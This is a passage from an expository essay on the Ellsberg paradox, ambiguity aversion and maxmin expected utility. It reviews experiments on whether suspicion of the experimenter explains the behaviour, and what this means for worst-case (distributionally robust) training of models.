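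| Choice 2: bet on red or yellow | $1 | $0 | $1 |
| Choice 2: bet on black or yellow | $0 | $1 | $1 |

Many people bet on red in choice 1 and on black or yellow in choice 2. Those bets have known chances of winning, 1/3 and 2/3. But no single probability distribution fits both choices. Someone who prefers red to black must think red more likely than black. Someone who prefers "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" must think that

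$$P(\text{black}) + P(\text{yellow}) > P(\text{red}) + P(\text{yellow}),$$

which makes black more likely than red. An unusual attitude to money can't remove the contradiction, because every bet pays either a dollar or nothing.

The two choices differ only in what a yellow ball pays, and within each choice both bets pay the same if a yellow ball is drawn. One of Savage's axioms, part of what he called the sure-thing principle, requires people to ignore a payoff that both bets share. People who choose as Ellsberg expected violate that axiom.

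Oechssler and Roomets (2014), in *A Test of Mechanical Ambiguity*, surveyed 40 experiments with urns of this kind. The share of people who counted as ambiguity averse ranged from 8% to 93%, with an average of about 57%. The average was 51% in the experiments that checked whether people strictly preferred the known odds or were just breaking a tie.

### Maxmin expected utility

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed in 1989 that such people have a set $\mathcal{P}$ of probability distributions in mind instead of one. They value an act $f$ by its lowest expected utility over the set:

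$$V(f) = \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}} \mathbb{E}_p[u(f)].$$

Suppose someone thinks the urn could hold anywhere from 15 to 45 black balls. In the worst case, a bet on black wins with probability 1/6, compared with 1/3 for red. A bet on red or yellow wins with probability 1/2 in its worst case, compared with 2/3 for black or yellow. The formula therefore gives both of the usual choices.

Gilboa and Schmeidler derived this formula from axioms about preferences. Most of the axioms also hold for expected utility, and two account for the difference.

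- **Uncertainty aversion.** If someone is indifferent between two acts, they like a random mixture of the two at least as much as either. Tossing Raiffa's coin to choose between black and yellow, for example, gives a known 1/3 chance of winning. (The axiom evaluates the mixture before the coin lands.)
- **Certainty independence.** Mixing two acts with the same sure payoff, in the same proportion, never reverses the preference between them. Expected utility requires this for a mixture with any third act. Gilboa and Schmeidler required it only for sure payoffs, which cannot offset a bad outcome of another bet.

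Kuhn and colleagues describe maxmin expected utility as a theoretical underpinning of distributionally robust optimisation. Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem supports the form of the worst-case formula, but it deduces the set of distributions from a person's preferences, whereas a designer has to choose the set first and deduce the model from it. The axioms give no basis for choosing one radius over another.

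The choice between the two filters shows how much depends on the set. Let the owner believe that $p$, the probability that most spam uses links, lies between $p_{\min}$ and $p_{\max}$. Filter A's worst case is $10 + 30p_{\max}$ and filter B's is $30 - 10p_{\min}$, so the owner installs B exactly when

$$3p_{\max} + p_{\min} > 2.$$

An owner with a range of 0.1 to 0.5 installs A. If the range is 0.1 to 0.7, the worst cases are 31 and 29, and the owner installs B.

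### A malevolent nature

This is the inequality that an expected-utility owner uses when the mail depends on the filter, with $p_{\max}$ replacing $p_A$ and $p_{\min}$ replacing $p_B$. The maxmin owner therefore acts as if certain that the spam will shift against whichever filter is running. Economists often describe ambiguity aversion in these terms. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues wrote in 2011 that such decision-makers "view themselves as playing a zero-sum game against (a malevolent) Nature".

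Dominiak and Duersch (2015), in *Benevolent and Malevolent Ellsberg Games*, point out that this is strange if taken literally. The person faces one urn but evaluates the two bets as if its contents changed between them. In the example above, the worst urn for a bet on black has 15 black balls, and the worst urn for a bet on red or yellow has 45 black balls.

Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent do not need anyone to take it literally. They adapted robust control, a branch of engineering that designs controllers for systems whose models may be wrong, to economic policy. In their approach, a policymaker has a reference model $P$ but doubts it. An imaginary agent replaces $P$ with another distribution $Q$ to raise the policymaker's loss, and pays a penalty for departing from $P$:

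$$\max_{Q}\ \left\{\mathbb{E}_Q[\text{loss}] - \kappa\, D(Q \parallel P)\right\}.$$

Here $D$ is relative entropy and $\kappa$ sets the size of the penalty. The policymaker picks the policy that minimizes this maximum. The agent is a device for finding policies that still work when the model is somewhat wrong.

For the two filters, with $p = 0.1$ in the reference model, the results are as follows.

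| $\kappa$ | $p$ that the agent picks against A | Penalised loss, A | Penalised loss, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.69 | 20.7 | 29.3 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 28.6 | 29.5 |
| 4 | 0.995 | 30.8 | 29.6 |

The owner switches to B only when the penalty is so low that the agent makes links almost certain. If the owner's records rule out such a change, the owner can keep A with some confidence, but an owner who sees how it might happen has learned something useful about A's weakness. This seems a good use of a fictitious adversary, because the owner still decides whether the change it makes is believable.

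### Suspecting the experimenter

Perhaps the people in Ellsberg's example face a real opponent, since in most experiments a person fills the urn and pays the winners. Ellsberg asked his readers to imagine that the person offering the bets knew no more about the urn than they did, but Dominiak and Duersch know of no experiment that fully meets his conditions.

Kadane (1992), in *Healthy scepticism as an expected-utility explanation*, argues that the usual choices are no paradox for someone who thinks the person offering the bets might behave strategically. A small calculation illustrates this. Let $s$ be the probability that the experimenter waits to see a bet and then arranges the unknown balls against it. Otherwise, black and yellow are equally likely. The chances of winning are

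- $1/3$ for red and $(1-s)/3$ for black,
- $2/3$ for black or yellow and $(2-s)/3$ for red or yellow.

If $s$ is 0.1, black wins 30% of the time instead of 33%, and red or yellow wins 63% of the time instead of 67%. The bets would be tied without suspicion, so any suspicion makes both of the usual choices strictly better. The probability of black now depends on the bet, just as the probability of links depended on the filter when a spammer could see it.

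This explanation works only if the experimenter can cheat after seeing the bet. If the experimenter filled the urn beforehand and cannot change it, one probability of black applies to both choices, and the contradiction returns. Suspicion also has to be stronger when the known bet is worse. If 9 of 30 balls are red and the other two colours are equally likely, a bet on black wins 35% of the time with an honest experimenter. Someone who still prefers red must think the chance of cheating is greater than 1/7.

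### Urns filled by friends and opponents

Dominiak and Duersch tested whether people care who fills the urn. They ran eleven sessions at the University of Heidelberg between 2010 and 2013, with 169 participants, and excluded one person who had taken part twice. In two versions of the experiment, they put people in anonymous pairs. One member of each pair received an urn with 10 red balls and added 20 more, in any mix of black and yellow. The other made Ellsberg's two choices, each for a prize of €4, and the experimenter drew a ball for each choice.

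In the benevolent version, the person who filled the urn earned whatever the bettor won. In the malevolent version, that person started with €12 and lost whatever the bettor won. In the standard version, the experimenter filled one urn for everyone and did not explain how. Bettors had the same information about the number of balls in all three versions, so a theory in which only that information matters predicts the same bets.

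| Who filled the urn | Bettors | Bet on the known odds in both choices |
|---|---|---|
| A partner with the same interests | 31 | 22.6% |
| A partner with opposed interests | 33 | 48.5% |
| The experimenter | 40 | 57.5% |

Fisher's exact test, which suits small groups, showed a significant difference between the friendly partner and the opponent (p = 0.039) and between the friendly partner and the experimenter (p = 0.004), but not between the opponent and the experimenter (p = 0.486). Most of the other bettors made choices consistent with believing that one unknown colour outnumbered the other. Such choices were more common with a friendly partner than with an opponent (p = 0.047) or the experimenter (p = 0.001). Only 8.7% of all bettors chose the unknown odds both times.

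Game theory explains why a friend might change the bets. If the friend adds 20 black balls and the bettor favours black, each bet wins with a probability of 2/3, and the pair can expect €5.33 each instead of the €4 that the known odds offer. Many pairs tried this, but they had no way to agree on a colour. Black was the choice of 62.5% of the bettors who favoured one colour, but only 52.9% of the friends who used a single colour. The bettors with friendly partners earned slightly less than people who chose at random could expect.

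Dominiak and Duersch concluded that people in ordinary Ellsberg experiments see themselves as playing against the experimenter, but the evidence is weaker than the p-values suggest. Someone who dislikes unknown odds but doesn't fear the experimenter might still accept them when a friend fills the urn, because coordination could pay more. The fall from 48.5% to 22.6% may therefore come from the chance to coordinate with a friend rather than from less suspicion of the experimenter. A partner paid a fixed wage would have been a better comparison. The groups are also too small to show that people treat the experimenter like an opponent. A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from 14 percentage points fewer bets on the known odds with the experimenter than with an opponent to 32 points more.

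Expected utility doesn't give people who face an opponent a reason to prefer the known odds, either, because in equilibrium the opponent adds ten balls of each colour and every pair of bets has the same expected payoff. The owner of the filters was in the same position at $p = 0.5$. Dominiak and Duersch acknowledge another difficulty, that 45.5% of the people who faced an opponent still favoured one unknown colour. They think some of them probably ignored the opponent.

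In the published version, *Interactive Ellsberg tasks*, Dominiak and Duersch (2019) conclude more cautiously that at least a quarter of people see the situation as interactive and that others behave as theories of ambiguity predict. This is a more reasonable reading of the results, and it allows for both suspicion and a separate dislike of unknown odds.

### Urns that nobody could rig

Oechssler and Roomets tried to remove the suspicion. They asked students to hammer nails into a board without telling them why, then made the board the back wall of a box. Later, a student would drop 21 rubber balls through the nails into black and white bags. The balls in the black bags set the number of blue marbles in an urn, and those in the white bags set the number of yellow ones. The urn also held 9 green marbles. Nobody, including the experimenters, could know the mixture in advance.

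Each student chose once between green and one of the unknown colours. Someone who thought blue and yellow equally likely would expect 10.5 marbles of each and should have avoided green. Yet 45.5% of 121 students bet on green. In a control group of 53, where the experimenters ran the machine in private and told students only that the mixture was unknown, 37.7% bet on green. If suspicion explained the choice, the control group should have bet on green more often. It did so less often, though the difference was not significant.

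The result was very different when other participants filled the urn. In the paid experiment in *Is ambiguity aversion a preference?* (Chen, 2024), each participant sent one of two symbols to everyone else in the session. Participants then bet either on a fair coin or on a symbol drawn from an urn containing the symbols the others had sent. More people bet on the urn than on the coin. An unpaid version with 418 people gave the same result in 14 of 16 sessions. Chen concludes that very few people, if any, are ambiguity averse to an economically meaningful extent.

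But symbols that people choose are easier to guess than the path of a rubber ball. In one of Chen's sessions, 60% of participants sent the same arrow, so anyone who guessed which arrow was more popular had roughly a 60% chance of winning, compared with 50% for the coin. Chen acknowledges that people may have bet on the urn because they trusted their guess. Chen also objects that Oechssler and Roomets told students the aim was to make the urn's contents unpredictable, which may have discouraged them from betting on it. Neither experiment is conclusive, but the box is closer to the case of a learner facing nature.

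Li, Fairley and Fenneman (2024), in *Does it matter how we produce ambiguity in experiments?*, tested four ways of filling the urn on 233 students. Either the experimenter filled it, a randomly chosen student filled it and left before hearing about the bets, or its contents were set by a lottery or by the decimals of temperatures in distant cities. All the students first picked their winning colours. They then chose between the urn and bets with known chances of winning, and the point at which they switched shows the known chance they considered equal to the urn.

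| Chance if all colours are equally likely | Experimenter | Student | Lottery | Temperatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26% | 23% | 24% | 26% |
| 50% | 46% | 48% | 47% | 49% |
| 90% | 73% | 72% | 76% | 75% |

The source made no significant difference to overall ambiguity aversion, which was above zero in all four groups. Letting students pick their colours may have removed most of the suspicion about the experimenter's urn too, so the comparison is not a strong test of Kadane's idea. The result does suggest that some aversion remains when people have little reason to be suspicious.

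The top row does not fit the worst-case rule. Someone who judged the urn by its worst case would value a one-in-ten chance at 10% or less, but these students valued it at about 25%. They treated unknown chances as closer to even than they were, which is pessimistic about likely wins and optimistic about unlikely ones. The design may explain part of this. The lists of known chances ran from 2% to 40% for the unlikely win and from 60% to 98% for the likely one, so careless answers near the middle of each list would produce a similar pattern.

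Jabarian and Lazarus (2023), in *A Two-Ball Ellsberg Paradox*, found an aversion that neither suspicion nor a worst case explains. They asked 708 Americans to value a gamble that pays $3 if two balls from an urn match in colour, with the first ball going back before the second draw. If a share $r$ of the balls is red and the rest are blue, the chance of a match is

$$r^2 + (1-r)^2,$$

which is 50% for an even mixture and higher for any other. With 60 red and 40 blue balls it is 52%. Whoever fills the urn can't push the chance below 50%. Even so, around half of the participants (the paper gives both 45% and 55%) preferred an urn with a known, even mixture, and on average people were willing to pay 8.5% more for it.

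A maxmin chooser would never strictly prefer the known urn here. Jabarian and Lazarus argue that most people understood the gamble, since they preferred the more uneven of two unknown mixtures. Jabarian and Lazarus also found that people who avoid ambiguity tend to avoid complicated lotteries with known odds. Some of what looks like ambiguity aversion may therefore be a dislike of working out the odds.

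### What each explanation would justify

To the extent that suspicion explains Ellsberg's choices, they are ordinary expected-utility choices by people who think someone may be working against them. Such people would have no reason to use minimax for the scans from four hospitals. For spam, their suspicion is the probability $a$ that an observing attacker is present, and filter B is the better choice only if $a$ is high enough.

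The experiments with the box and the temperatures suggest that some people dislike unknown odds even when they have nobody to suspect. A learner could have the same attitude towards nature, but it would take a separate argument to show that the attitude is reasonable. Similarly, Wald's ignorance of nature's choice did not show that he should expect the worst.

Savage's own test of an axiom was whether people wanted to follow it after thinking it over. By that standard, ambiguity aversion does fairly well. Chen cites a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky in which 80% of people still made Ellsberg's choices after hearing the arguments.

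The strongest objection concerns new information. Return to the person who thinks the urn holds between 15 and 45 black balls, and who prefers "black or yellow", with its sure 2/3, to "red or yellow". Suppose a friend who has seen the ball offers to reveal, before the person chooses, whether it is yellow. If it is, both bets win. If it isn't, the person must compare red with black:

- red wins with a probability of at least $30/(30+45)$, or 40%,
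- black wins with a probability of at least $15/(30+15)$, or 33%.

The person now picks red, so accepting the friend's offer amounts to betting on red or yellow, which has a worst case of 50% before the draw. By this person's own standard, free and truthful information has lowered the guaranteed chance of winning from 67% to 50%, so the person should pay the friend not to share it. An expected-utility maximiser never has a reason to pay to avoid such information.

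The person can avoid the problem by committing in advance to black or yellow. A program could easily keep such a commitment, but people seem less inclined to. Dominiak, Duersch and Lefort found in 2012 that participants in an experiment of this kind tended to judge the remaining bets again from scratch. The objection is serious for a learner that will receive more data and may want to revise its choice.

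### The appeal to psychology

Kuhn and colleagues write that evidence from psychology and neuroscience supports the worst-case criterion, because it indicates that many decision-makers have a low tolerance for ambiguity. They cite brain scans in which the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, was more active when people faced unknown odds. They also cite research linking such choices to genes and stress hormones, and a study in which rhesus macaques avoided unknown odds when gambling for juice.

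The brain scans might show suspicion, since Dominiak and Duersch note that another team found activity in the amygdala when people judged whether someone was deceiving them. The macaques are better evidence that aversion to ambiguity is separate from suspicion, because a monkey is unlikely to suspect an experimenter of trying to save money. But disliking unknown odds is not the same as judging every option by its worst case, as the students who overvalued a one-in-ten chance show.

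Brain scans can help explain why people avoid unknown odds, but even perfect evidence about this aversion would not show that a trained model should have it. People also have well-documented habits that no designer would build into a model on purpose, such as continuing to fund a failing project because they have already spent money on it. The model has no discomfort to relieve, and the losses fall on the patients or the owner of the mail, so the designer needs a reason that concerns them.

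Respect for those people can be such a reason. Suppose a medical program compares two treatments. Large trials put the first treatment's success rate at 60%, while limited evidence puts the second's between 50% and 75%. A patient who has thought about it and still prefers the known rate is entitled to the first treatment. Chen similarly argues that public policy should take account of people's preferences but not their mistakes.

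This reason does not extend to minimax training in general. Patients differ, and in most of the experiments a large minority or more did not avoid the unknown odds. A program that ranked treatments by their worst case would recommend the first to everybody. If it reported both ranges instead, cautious patients could choose the first treatment and others could choose the second. Ambiguity aversion also concerns a patient's own prospects, so someone who dislikes an unknown success rate has not expressed a view about how much training should alter the pixels of a scan.
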